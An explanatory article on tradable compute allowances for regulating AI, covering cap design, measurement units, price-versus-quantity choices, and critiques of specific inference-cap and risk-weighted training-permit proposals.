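# Tradable Compute Allowances: Scheme Design, Brokers and Banks

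## What a tradable compute allowance is

A tradable compute allowance is a right to use or install a fixed amount of compute, the processing power that trains AI models and later runs them (running them is called "inference"). A regulator sets a limit on total compute, issues allowances that add up to the limit, and lets firms sell them to one another. The design comes from pollution control, where governments have long used it to limit sulphur and carbon emissions.

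People who want to regulate AI often focus on compute because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can therefore detect large concentrations of chips, deny them to particular users and measure what the chips do.

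No government had a compute allowance scheme for AI in force in December 2026, but several had been proposed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) suggests allowances for running models. Other 2026 proposals call for risk-weighted permits for large training runs, or auctioned permits to build computing capacity. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey from September, lists compute permits among the policies economists have proposed, along with taxes on compute, robots and tokens.

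### The life of an allowance

Suppose a regulator decides that AI firms in its territory may use a billion hours of H100 time next year. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a standard for comparing other chips.) The regulator issues 1,000 allowances, each good for a million hours. Those 1,000 are the cap, and only the regulator can add to them. Pollution control also uses a looser design, the credit programme, in which every firm that stays under a baseline earns credits for the difference. Bornstein and Bedi point out that a credit programme has no cap, so total use can keep rising as new firms arrive and earn credits.

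The regulator then auctions the allowances to firms or gives them away. It can base free allocations on each firm's past use (grandfathering) or on its output multiplied by an efficiency standard (benchmarking). The usual argument for free allocation is that firms that have to pay might move somewhere outside the cap (leakage). Say Firm A gets 400 allowances free, and the official registry shows 400 in its account.

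During the year, Firm A wins more customers than it planned for and buys 50 allowances from Firm B, and the registry transfers them. Throughout the year, Firm A has to keep a record of what its chips do, and someone has to check it. Recording and checking chip use is the least settled step for AI. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed only in November that companies report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports.

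At the end of the year, the compliance period, Firm A's record comes to 430 million hours. It surrenders 430 allowances, the regulator cancels them, and 20 remain. If the rules allow carry-over, Firm A keeps the 20 for next year. (Carbon traders call this banking, though no bank need be involved.)

If Firm A's recorded use had been 470 million hours, it would have been 20 allowances short and would have owed a penalty. If the fine is 10 per missing allowance and the market price has risen to 12, a firm saves money by paying the fine. The fine then acts as a ceiling on the price, and total use exceeds the cap. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the firm to hand over the missing allowances later, in addition to paying the fine.

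### Rights, machines and price contracts

An allowance only gives a firm legal permission to use compute. The firm still needs chips to train anything, and a firm with a full data centre has to leave it switched off if it has no allowances. It helps to distinguish this legal right from two other things that people already trade or want to trade.

A tradable compute allowance is a right to compute, separate from both computing capacity and financial contracts on the price of that capacity. Data-centre operators rent out machine time, often for several years at a stretch, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*, and buyers also get second-hand capacity through middlemen. The financial contracts pay out money and deliver no machine time. The exchange group CME, for example, has proposed cash-settled futures of 730 GPU-hours each, roughly one chip for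 one month. A company can protect itself against a rise in rental prices and still have to pay for machines it reserved and no longer needs, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). Under an allowance scheme, the same company might also have machines and a price hedge but no right to compute.

Several kinds of firm stand between buyers and sellers in such markets. A broker finds the other side of a trade and takes a fee. Ornn, for example, matches spare data-centre capacity with startups that want short contracts, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*; other compute brokers advertise on WhatsApp and Telegram. A bank can lend money against allowances, hold them for clients, trade them on its own account or promise a client a set price for next year. An exchange brings bids and offers together under common rules and publishes the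 resulting prices. A clearing house buys from the seller and sells to the buyer in each trade, and it collects deposits from both so that one firm's bankruptcy doesn't leave the other unpaid.

Exchanges and clearing houses work best when every unit is the same, but units of compute differ. *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, asked for public comment in August 2026 and noted that compute may not yet be standardised, interchangeable or liquid enough for derivatives contracts. Allowances avoid part of this problem because the law can make them identical, but it must then define what each one measures.

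### What a cap can count

The most direct way to measure compute use is to count floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A cap on FLOP applies to actual use and ignores idle machines, but it doesn't account for what the operations achieve. If a developer finds a way to do the same job with half the arithmetic, the same allowances cover twice as many jobs. A plain count also treats an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, though the 8-bit operation takes fewer resources.

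Chip time is easier to log. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of its workloads in GPU-hours, with a weight for each type of chip. The weights are essential because chips differ in speed. Going by the figures in *AI chip production*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, an hour on Nvidia's older A100 equals about 0.32 of an H100-hour, an hour on the H20 about 0.15, and an hour on AMD's MI300X about 1.3. Even with good weights, GPU-hours don't measure how much of a chip's capacity was used. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. A training run that keeps it at 40% of that peak performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in the same GPU-hour.

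The weights also depend on the job. Epoch AI has built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents, with long documents already in memory. One GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, scores as high as eight H200s on that index, although its lead in peak arithmetic speed is far smaller, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Memory and the links between chips account for much of the gap. The factor of eight comes from a model of the hardware, and in a test with a real AI model the GB300 reached only about half its predicted throughput, so the figure would be an unreliable one to write into law. Still, a regulator who set weights by peak speed would require too few allowances for inference on the newest chips.

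A cap can instead limit what firms install. US export rules rate chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand; for the H100 that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. An inspector can count chips and add up their scores without reading anyone's logs. But the total is the same whether the chips run all year or sit unused, and it still ignores memory.

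Electrical power is the other measure of installed capacity, and the crudest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing power went from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Computing power per watt therefore rose by about three quarters in two years, and a cap on watts would not have limited that gain. The rule would also have to specify whether it covers the power used by the chips alone or by the whole data centre. AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts worldwide in late 2025, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The chips used 11.8 of those gigawatts, and the rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment.

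Sastry and colleagues warned that a narrow model can be dangerous even with very little compute. A cap aimed at large users will not catch such a model, whichever of these units the cap uses.

### Why let firms trade

If a regulator lets firms sell their compute quotas, both buyer and seller can gain without any increase in total compute. Suppose one more unit of compute would be worth 5 to Firm A, and the last unit Firm B holds is worth 2 to Firm B. If B sells that unit to A at 3.5, each firm is better off by 1.5. If the next unit is worth 4 to A and 3 to B, B sells it at the same price and each firm gains another 0.5. The unit after that would be worth 3 to A and 4 to B, so trade stops. The two firms have gained 4 in total, and the regulator didn't need to know what compute was worth to either of them.

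Economists make the same argument for pollution permits and pollution taxes. Both leave the cuts to whoever can make them most cheaply, as Hsu explains in *Prices versus quantities*.

The argument assumes that a unit does the same harm whichever firm uses it. If A would use the first unit for a risky training run, and the added risk to everyone else comes to 4, then a trade that makes the two firms richer by 3 leaves the world worse off by 1. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* generalizes this worry: when the regulated goods aren't close substitutes, fixed quotas can beat tradable ones, even if the regulator sets exchange rates between the goods. Training and inference may well not be close substitutes, which would be a reason to cap them separately.

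Trade also needs enough traders. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. With so few large holders, one of them could manipulate the allowance price, or hoard allowances so that a smaller rival can't get enough.

### Fixing the quantity or fixing the price

A regulator can also tax each unit of compute instead of capping the total. If it knew exactly what compute was worth to firms, the tax and the cap could produce the same result. Because it doesn't, it may set either one at the wrong level, and the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 how to work out which error would do less harm.

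Suppose a regulator expects that, at 100 units of compute, one more unit would be worth 10 to firms and cause 10 of harm. Each further unit is worth 1 less to firms than the one before. If firms actually value every unit at 3 more than the regulator expected, then under a cap of 100, use stays at 100 and the allowance price rises from 10 to 13, while under a tax of 10 per unit, use rises to 103.

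Whether the tax or the cap is better depends on how quickly harm grows. If each further unit does 0.5 more harm than the last, the ideal amount is 102, so the tax overshoots by 1 and the cap falls short by 2. If each does 2 more, the ideal is 101, so the tax is off by 2 and the cap by 1. Weitzman's rule generalises this: setting a price is better when marginal harm rises more gently than the marginal cost of cutting back, and setting a quantity is better when it rises more steeply. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019), the rule still holds when several governments regulate at once, provided their uncertainties are independent. *Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023) notes that uncertainty about the level of harm does not enter the formula, so only the slope matters.

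Nobody has measured how steeply the harms from AI rise as compute use grows. Someone who worries mainly about electricity and water has reason to favour a tax, since those harms increase gradually, while someone who thinks that danger rises sharply beyond a certain scale has reason to favour a cap.

A FLOP tax charges for the operations that an allowance would limit. A token tax instead charges for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define it as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, so a 10% tax on a $1 token bill raises 10 cents. They prefer it to a FLOP tax, which falls as models become more efficient. If a developer halves the operations needed to generate 1,000 tokens of website code, the code still replaces just as much human work and the token tax is unchanged, but the FLOP tax halves.

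That is a good argument if the purpose is to raise revenue. It is much weaker if the purpose is to limit compute, because a tax on sales to final consumers doesn't cover training or the models a company runs for its own research. Irwin and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of tokens in the same sentence varies with the language and the software that splits up the text, and that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit. Growiec and colleagues doubt that a token tax would keep raising revenue in the long run. In their model of an economy where AI can do every essential task, income gradually shifts from AI services to the scarce hardware they run on, leaving almost nothing for a token tax to collect.

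*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another option, a percentage tax on purchases of data-centre compute. This tax needs no table of chip weights, because better chips cost more to rent and the tax on them is therefore higher. As with any tax, firms choose how much compute they buy in total.

### The growth a cap would face

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI put the rate at roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues expect about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times the number in 2026.

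Growth like this makes the level of a cap very hard to choose. If firms' demand rose 2.5-fold a year and the regulator raised the cap by 50% a year, then after two years allowances would cover 2.25 times today's compute while firms wanted 6.25 times, and the price of allowances would rise. A generous cap, set at ten times today's level, would restrain nobody for about two and a half years.

The effect of a cap also depends on the unit it uses. In the year to mid-2026, the world's installed AI compute grew 2.6-fold measured by peak 8-bit speed and 4.6-fold measured by capacity to run agents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a cap had held total peak speed flat that year while firms replaced old chips with new ones in the same proportions, the capacity to run agents would still have risen by about three quarters.

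## Allowances for running AI models: the Bornstein and Bedi proposal

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi propose a scheme modeled closely on existing carbon markets. They want AI companies to compete on efficiency instead of scale. They think the race to build larger models has shut out academics and small companies and increased emissions. They hope a market in allowances would help with both problems, because companies would use less compute and efficient ones could earn money by selling spare allowances.

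### What the cap covers

Each year a regulator would give every large AI company a number of "AI Allowances", say ten of one megawatt each, to use on inference for consumers. Companies could trade the allowances during the year and carry unused ones over to later years. A company that used more than it held would face a harsh penalty. Training would be exempt, and so would any company whose operations fall below a threshold. Bornstein and Bedi don't say how harsh the penalty would be or give a number for the threshold.

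Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they think a cap on all compute would be unrealistic and would hurt research. They also point out that AI companies earn most of their revenue from inference, and they cite studies that attribute an outsized share of AI's emissions to inference.

Bornstein and Bedi assume that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations each, or 7.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, which they round up to one "ronnaFLOP" (10²⁷). They put the electricity at 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average draw of about 35 megawatts, so OpenAI would have needed roughly 35 of the one-megawatt allowances. That draw is less than a fiftieth of Epoch AI's 1.9-gigawatt estimate for OpenAI's whole fleet. The estimate per prompt may be much too low, because it assumes 750 tokens for the prompt and answer together, and models that reason at length or work as agents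 use far more. If it isn't, a cap on consumer inference would miss nearly all of the company's compute.

The exemption also lets a company that runs short of allowances in October switch its inference chips to training, which doesn't reduce its electricity use. The company can also use extra compute to train a smaller model that needs less compute to run.

Training a model isn't always easy to distinguish from running it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes large numbers of answers and a grader scores them, so much of the training consists of running the model. An inspector who could see only that the chips were busy wouldn't know whether the company owed allowances.

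### Free allowances and "AI leakage"

Bornstein and Bedi would give away all the allowances to prevent "AI leakage", their term for companies moving outside the cap. The EU tests for this risk sector by sector in its carbon market, according to the European Commission's *Carbon leakage*. It multiplies a sector's trade intensity (imports plus exports, divided by imports plus production) by its emissions intensity, and treats the risk as significant if the result is above 0.2. Bornstein and Bedi have no such figure for AI and only "surmise" that companies would leave. They also list the EU among the systems that distribute allowances for free, which is only partly right. Auctioning has been the EU's default since 2013, according to López Hernández's *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (2026), and free allowances go mainly to industries at risk of leakage.

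Free allowances don't necessarily stop companies from moving abroad, either. Suppose a company receives 100 allowances and the market price is 5. Each allowance it uses costs it 5, because it could have sold the allowance instead, just as if it had bought the allowance at auction. If the company may keep its allowances after moving its inference abroad, it can move and sell them all for 500. Free allocation gives a company a reason to stay only if it must keep computing in the country to receive the allowances.

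### Grandfathering and benchmarking

Under grandfathering, a company's allocation depends on its history:

A = γ × H

A is the number of allowances the company receives, H is its use in some baseline period, and γ (gamma) is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the allocation. A company with a baseline of 10 and a γ of 0.9 gets 9 allowances. If the baseline period is already over, the company can no longer change H, and the regulator knows the total in advance. The drawback is that a company founded after the baseline period gets nothing. Bornstein and Bedi reject grandfathering for a different reason. They cite research finding that it encourages investment in efficient technology less than benchmarking does.

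Benchmarking uses output instead:

A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, B is the benchmark (a standard amount of pollution per unit of output) and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1. If a steel plant makes 1,000 tonnes of steel and the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the plant receives 1,500 allowances. If it emits 1.8 tonnes per tonne, it has to buy 300 more. The EU sets each benchmark at the average of the cleanest 10% of plants. A regulator could raise C for a company that runs on clean energy or might otherwise leave, and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke the rules last year or abuses a monopoly.

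For AI, Bornstein and Bedi let O be the number of operations the company performs and B a standard number of watts per operation. The company can then perform

F = A / E

operations, where E is its own watts per operation. Take two companies with an output of 10 each, and set B and C at 1. Each gets 10 allowances. The first has an E of 0.8 and can perform 12.5 operations, while the second has an E of 1.25 and can perform only 8.

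The proposal's "watts per FLOP" should be joules per FLOP. A watt is a rate, one joule per second, while a FLOP is a single operation. A chip that runs for two hours instead of one performs twice as many operations at the same wattage, so its watts per FLOP halve even though it is no more efficient. The allowances should also be amounts of energy, such as megawatt-hours. The fix is easy, but without it a company couldn't tell whether a one-megawatt allowance gave it 8,760 megawatt-hours to use as it liked over the year or limited its power draw at every moment.

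### How the model works

Bornstein and Bedi use a small model to show that a company would compute less under their scheme. Without a scheme, the company chooses its yearly number of operations, x, to make this payoff as large as possible:

u = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term represents the errors of the company's AI model, which shrink as x grows, at a rate set by k. The second term is the cost of computing, where a is the cost per operation. The payoff is always negative, so the best result is the one closest to zero.

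At the best x, one more operation reduces errors by exactly as much as it costs. In symbols, k·x^(−k−1) = a, which gives

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the scheme, the company has allowances for F operations and can trade them at a price b per operation. Let y be the amount it sells, with a negative y meaning that it buys. Because allowances are worth money, it never leaves any unused, so y = F − x. Its payoff becomes

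u = −x^(−k) − ax + b(F − x)

Each operation now costs a + b, since the company also gives up an allowance it could have sold. The same step as before gives

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) and y* = F − x*

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.07. If F is 10, the company sells the remaining 2.93, and its payoff rises from −0.200 to −0.183. The company is better off whenever F is above roughly 8.3. This is the basis for the claim that a cap can leave companies better off.

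The error term is an odd choice for inference because it comes from research on how AI models improve with more compute and data. A company that serves twice as many customers gets about twice the revenue, not a better AI model, and the formula leaves out revenue from customers. A better formula would still have companies use less when each operation costs more, but the size of the reduction is less certain. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, doubling the cost per operation cuts use by 29% if k is 1 and by almost half if k is close to zero, and they don't estimate k.

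Bornstein and Bedi wrote in the January version that they had validated the framework "empirically". In the revision they describe the same results as simulations, which is more accurate because the graphs only plot the formulas for different values of a, b and F.

### Where the price comes from

F doesn't appear in the formula for x*, so a company would perform 7.07 operations whether it had allowances for 5 or 500. The cap therefore has no effect in this model. All of the reduction comes from the price b, which Bornstein and Bedi assume. A tax of b on every operation would produce the same reduction.

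In a real market the price depends on the cap, because every sale needs a buyer. Suppose every company is like the one above, with F = 10. At a price of 0.01 they would all want to sell 2.93 and none would want to buy, so none could get the improved payoff of −0.183. The price would fall to zero, where the surplus disappears, and every company would go back to performing 10 operations. Carry-over, which the model leaves out, could hold the price above zero if companies expected allowances to become scarce later.

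A market with a real price needs a cap below what companies would otherwise use, and it needs companies that differ if they are to trade. Let k be 1 again, and suppose an efficient company has costs of 0.005 per operation and an inefficient one has costs of 0.02. With no scheme they perform 14.1 and 7.1 operations, or 21.2 in total. Now give each of them allowances for 8. The price has to satisfy

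1/√(0.005 + b) + 1/√(0.02 + b) = 16

and the solution is about 0.0055. The efficient company performs 9.74 operations, so it buys 1.74 from the inefficient one, which performs 6.26.

Here the efficient company buys allowances, because computing is cheap for it and it wants to do more. Bornstein and Bedi predict the opposite, that efficient companies will sell their surplus to inefficient ones. The efficient company also ends up worse off than with no scheme, while the inefficient company gains.

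Bornstein and Bedi's prediction does hold if the allowances are for energy, as their text requires, although in their equations companies trade allowances for operations. Suppose the efficient company needs 0.5 units of energy per operation and the inefficient one needs 2, energy costs 0.01 per unit, and each company gets allowances for 8 units. Costs per operation are the same as before, but the inefficient company needs four times as many allowances for each operation. The market clears at about 0.0076 per unit of energy, and the efficient company sells allowances for 2.67 units.

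| | No scheme | Allowances for operations | Allowances for energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, efficient company | 14.1 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Operations, inefficient company | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Total operations | 21.2 | 16 | 16 |
| Efficient company's trade | none | buys 1.74 | sells 2.67 |
| Payoff, efficient company | −0.141 | −0.161 | −0.127 |
| Payoff, inefficient company | −0.283 | −0.275 | −0.314 |

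So the choice of unit determines who pays whom. Energy allowances also don't fix the number of operations, and both totals equal 16 only because of the numbers chosen in this example. When the inefficient company sells one unit of energy to the efficient one, it gives up half an operation and the buyer gains two.

In both versions, the two companies together are worse off than with no scheme. The model always gives this result when the cap binds, because each company had already chosen the amount of compute that suited it best and the payments between them cancel out. Real companies might gain as a group, at their customers' expense, if they all served fewer requests and prices rose.

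### Rewarding companies for past use

The examples so far assume a cap, but the benchmarking formula doesn't set one. In the EU's formula, output is measured in tonnes of a product such as steel, while the regulator wants to limit emissions. Bornstein and Bedi measure output in operations, which are also what they want companies to use less of. A company that computes more this year can therefore claim more allowances next year, and the formula doesn't limit the total that companies can claim.

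Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and the number of operations to fall with it. But combining the two formulas gives F = O × C × B/E, so if B and E both fall by 20%, F does not change. The industry uses less energy per operation, and the number of operations can keep growing.

The formula also refunds most of the price. If a company is exactly as efficient as the benchmark, an extra operation uses up one operation's worth of allowances now and brings back the same amount next year. If the allowance price holds steady and the company values next year's money at 10% less than this year's, the net cost of the allowances for that operation is a tenth of b. With a and b at 0.01, use would fall from 10 to only about 9.5, instead of to 7.07 without the refund.

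*Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* (Fischer, 2001) analyses the general case. Allocation by output combines a tax on emissions with a subsidy to output. Companies still have the full incentive to lower their emissions per unit, but too little incentive to produce fewer units. Where the rule fixes only an average rate, total emissions depend on how much companies produce. For example, in an American programme of the 1980s, the government set an average amount of lead per gallon of leaded petrol, and refineries that used less could sell credits to those that used more.

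Power plants seem to respond to such subsidies. *Updating Allowance Allocations in Cap-and-Trade* (2017) compares American states in a market for nitrogen oxide allowances. Some states kept each plant's allocation fixed, while others updated it. Updating raised the use of efficient gas plants by 5 percentage points of their capacity. Coal plants ran as much as before or slightly less, so the effect may depend a lot on the technology.

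Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's method, which adjusts an allocation only when the two-year average of output moves by 15% or more. This weakens the link between output and allowances for a steel plant whose production hardly changes. It would have little effect in AI, where installed compute more than doubled in the year to mid-2026 and most companies would pass the 15% threshold every year.

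A regulator could restore the cap by reducing every claim by the same percentage. The EU does this when companies claim more free allowances than it has reserved. López Hernández reports that the share of each claim granted fell from 94.27% in 2013 to 78.01% in 2020. If AI companies claimed 20 allowances under a cap of 16, each would get 80% of its claim. The total would then be fixed, but a company could still increase its share by computing more. Fischer shows that the allowance price then has to be higher to achieve the same reduction.

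*On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Böhringer and Lange, 2003) shows in a two-period model that allocating allowances by past emissions can be efficient in a closed market, where the price depends on the firms inside it. Intuitively, every firm wants the extra allowances it would get later for emitting now, so today's price rises until it cancels out that reward. Allocating by past output isn't efficient in a closed market. If the price is set outside the market, as b is in Bornstein and Bedi's model, the most efficient allocation doesn't depend on each firm's earlier choices.

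China has run a large carbon market without a fixed total of allowances since 2021. Its regulator allocates allowances per unit of output, using benchmarks that fall over time (Jain, Jenarthan and Prado, 2026, *China*). The government now plans to move to absolute caps, starting as early as 2027 with industries whose emissions are fairly stable. Under those caps, a company that produces more won't automatically receive more allowances (ICAP, *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope*). The lack of a fixed total would matter even more for AI, which is growing much faster than steel or electricity.

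Another fix would be to make O a measure of service, such as answered requests, and B a standard amount of energy per request. A company that learned to answer the same requests with half the operations would then keep its full allocation and could sell the allowances it saved. Under the current formula, its O would halve, and so would its allocation. However, requests vary greatly in difficulty, and a company could inflate its count by splitting one task into several.

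### Growth, innovation and national security

Bornstein and Bedi set out the main objections to their scheme at some length but answer them only briefly, mostly elsewhere in the paper. On growth, they cite an estimate by Coffey and colleagues that regulation slowed the American economy by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. They answer with the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental rules can push companies to find savings they would otherwise have missed.

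Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that couldn't get the best chips because of American export rules. Its models matched the leading ones at a fraction of the cost, partly by running only a portion of the network for each token. This is decent evidence that scarcity leads to cleverer engineering, but weaker evidence that it doesn't harm growth, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. And DeepSeek's savings came largely from using fewer operations, which the benchmarking formula doesn't reward.

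Google is a harder case for Bornstein and Bedi because, by the figures they cite, it cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold without an allowance scheme. They reply that the existing incentive to cut emissions is indirect and insufficient, because total emissions kept rising as people used AI more. That is a good argument for a fixed cap, but their proposed scheme doesn't have one.

Bornstein and Bedi worry that compliance costs keep small companies out of the market. They cite a cost of up to $35,000 a year for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is trivial for Google but may not be for a startup. Free allowances and the threshold would both help, although a company near the threshold would have to count its operations to find out whether the rules applied to it.

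The security objection is that a country that restrains its AI companies may fall behind a rival in developing decisive weapons or other dangerous capabilities. Exempting training answers much of this objection, since a company could still train a model of any size. But the exemption also means the scheme does little to address concerns about what such a model could do.

### Would small, efficient companies gain?

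Bornstein and Bedi expect that small, efficient companies would earn money by selling spare allowances, and that some might stay in business because of it. The smallest companies, which fall below the threshold, would receive no allowances to sell. Nor would most academics, because they don't run large services for consumers. Exemption might still give small companies an advantage, since their larger competitors would have to pay for allowances. It would also give growing companies a reason to stay just under the threshold.

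Fast-growing companies above the threshold can run short of allowances, because allocations are based on average output over the previous two years. For example, a startup might double its output every year, from 1 two years ago to 2 last year and 4 this year. It needs 0.8 units of energy per operation, against a benchmark of 1. Its two-year average is 1.5, so it receives 1.5 allowances, but it needs 3.2 and has to buy 1.7. A large competitor with the same efficiency and a steady output of 100 receives 100 allowances, needs 80 and can sell 20. The startup may therefore have to buy allowances from its competitor to grow, even though it is more efficient than the benchmark.

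Small companies may not be the efficient ones in any case. Energy per operation depends heavily on the chip, and the largest companies can usually buy the newest chips first or design their own. A small company would earn money from the scheme if it was over the threshold, had good hardware and wasn't growing quickly, but few AI startups meet all three conditions.

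## Risk-weighted permits for large training runs

In February 2026 the economist Joel Christoph proposed a permit market for training, which Bornstein and Bedi's scheme exempts. In his plan, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a regulator uses compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and caps the total compute for those runs. Developers obtain permits and can trade them. Independent evaluations feed into a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits each developer needs. Random audits and escalating penalties enforce the rules. Auctioning permits would raise money, some of which could pay for auditors in countries that have none. Countries could also agree to accept one another's audits. Christoph gives no numbers for the cap, the multiplier, the chance of an audit or the penalties.

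### What the multiplier does

The number of permits a developer owes is

permits = compute × multiplier

A developer with 100 permits can use 125 units of compute at a multiplier of 0.8, but only about 67 at 1.5. The cap therefore fixes the amount of risk-weighted compute, while the physical amount can change. If every developer moved from 1.5 to 0.8, total training compute could rise by 88% without the regulator issuing any new permits.

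If the multiplier accurately measured risk per unit of compute, trades could change total compute without changing total risk. An accurate multiplier would also help with the problem that a trade can move compute from a safe use to a dangerous one. When a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 sells 30 permits to a developer with a multiplier of 1.5, the seller gives up 37.5 units of compute and the buyer gains only 20.

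The multiplier also gives developers a financial reason to be careful. If permits cost 5 each, a developer planning a run of 100 units saves 150 by lowering its multiplier from 1.2 to 0.9, so it is worth spending up to 150 on better safeguards. Further improvements save less if the whole industry becomes safer, because developers then need fewer permits for the same runs and the permit price falls.

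A low multiplier is in effect a discount on compute, and such discounts can backfire. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competing developers who split their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer usually made a disaster less likely if that developer cared much more about safety than its rivals, but often made it more likely if the developer cared only somewhat more.

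A fixed multiplier also treats ten runs of 10 units as equal to one run of 100. If most of the danger comes from the single most capable model, the one large run is riskier, so the multiplier should rise with run size.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists as an advantage that a regulator can measure compute before a model is built, but nobody can test a model's safeguards until the model exists. A regulator could set a provisional multiplier based on the developer's security and past record, then correct it after training. But a developer that bought 80 permits for a run of 100 units, expecting a multiplier of 0.8, would need 40 more if the final figure were 1.2, and it would have already used the compute.

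### Risk weights in banking

Christoph compares the multiplier to the risk weights in bank regulation. Jager and Schulz explain that under the Basel Accords, a bank's equity capital must exceed a set share of its risk-weighted assets. The 1988 version set the share at 8%, according to *Risks of financial derisking*, so a loan of 100 required 8 of capital if its weight was 100% and 4 if its weight was 50%. From 2004, banks with good enough modelling teams could use their own models to calculate the capital a loan required. Such a bank saves money whenever its model underestimates risk. Christoph acknowledges that bank rules have a gaming problem but doesn't say how large it is.

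Weights can also fail without gaming if they measure the wrong risk. Michaels argues in *Who Is Risk Taking For?* that Silicon Valley Bank failed partly because of decades-old rules about what counts as safe. The bank had bought long-dated, government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default but lost value when interest rates rose. Similarly, a multiplier based on protection against misuse could reward a developer whose model refuses dangerous requests but is hard to control.

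Christoph wants independent evaluators to inform the multiplier, which is better than letting developers grade themselves, but developers who can choose their evaluator will look for a lenient one. The evaluators also aren't ready, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack key features that are standard in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. A regulator could deny multipliers below 1 to developers that have passed only the lowest level.

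Bank supervisors can also compare risk weights with records of defaults on huge numbers of loans. There are few frontier training runs and, hopefully, very few disasters, so nobody could check whether a developer weighted 1.5 is about twice as dangerous as one weighted 0.8. The weight would be a judgement, and developers would have good reason to try to influence it. According to *Capital Regulation as Climate Policy* (Michaels, 2023), the US Congress gave bank regulators wide discretion over risk weights, mostly free from court review, and has overturned their decisions when it disagreed. An AI regulator with similar discretion could expect heavy lobbying.

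### Audits and penalties

Let K be the cost of the permits a developer avoids buying, q the chance that the regulator finds the breach, and F the total penalty, including the cost of any permits the developer then has to buy. Cheating saves K and costs qF on average, so the penalty deters only if

F > K / q

If the regulator finds one breach in five, the total penalty must be more than five times the permit cost avoided to deter breaches. A developer that is 40 permits short at a price of 5 avoids paying 200, so its penalty must exceed 1,000. A rise in the permit price can make any fixed penalty too small, so it is safer to set the penalty as a multiple of that price.

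The condition depends on the chance of finding a breach, which is lower than the chance of an audit. If an audit detects a breach only half the time, the regulator has to audit two runs in five to find one breach in five. The developer must also be able to pay the penalty. A startup with assets of 600 can't lose more than 600, so to deter it from avoiding a cost of 200, the regulator needs to find more than one breach in three.

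Escalating penalties work best on firms that face the same decision repeatedly. A developer might make only one enormous training run a year, and a lead gained by cheating once could be worth more than the later fines. The first penalty therefore needs to be large enough to deter cheating by itself.

K, the gain from cheating, can also be far larger than the price of the missing permits. If no one will sell permits, a developer can't train its model without breaking the rules, so cheating gains it the value of the whole run.

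Random audits suit schemes that cover thousands of factories, but with only a few dozen declared training runs a year, a regulator could check them all and save random inspections for data centres that might host undeclared ones. Christoph doesn't want the regulator to police every run in real time, and worries that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private innovation. How much an inspector needs to see depends on how compute use is measured.

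### A market with a handful of traders

Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, so each would know that its own trades move the permit price. The standard analysis of this problem is *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1982), which models one large firm trading with many small ones that take the price as given.

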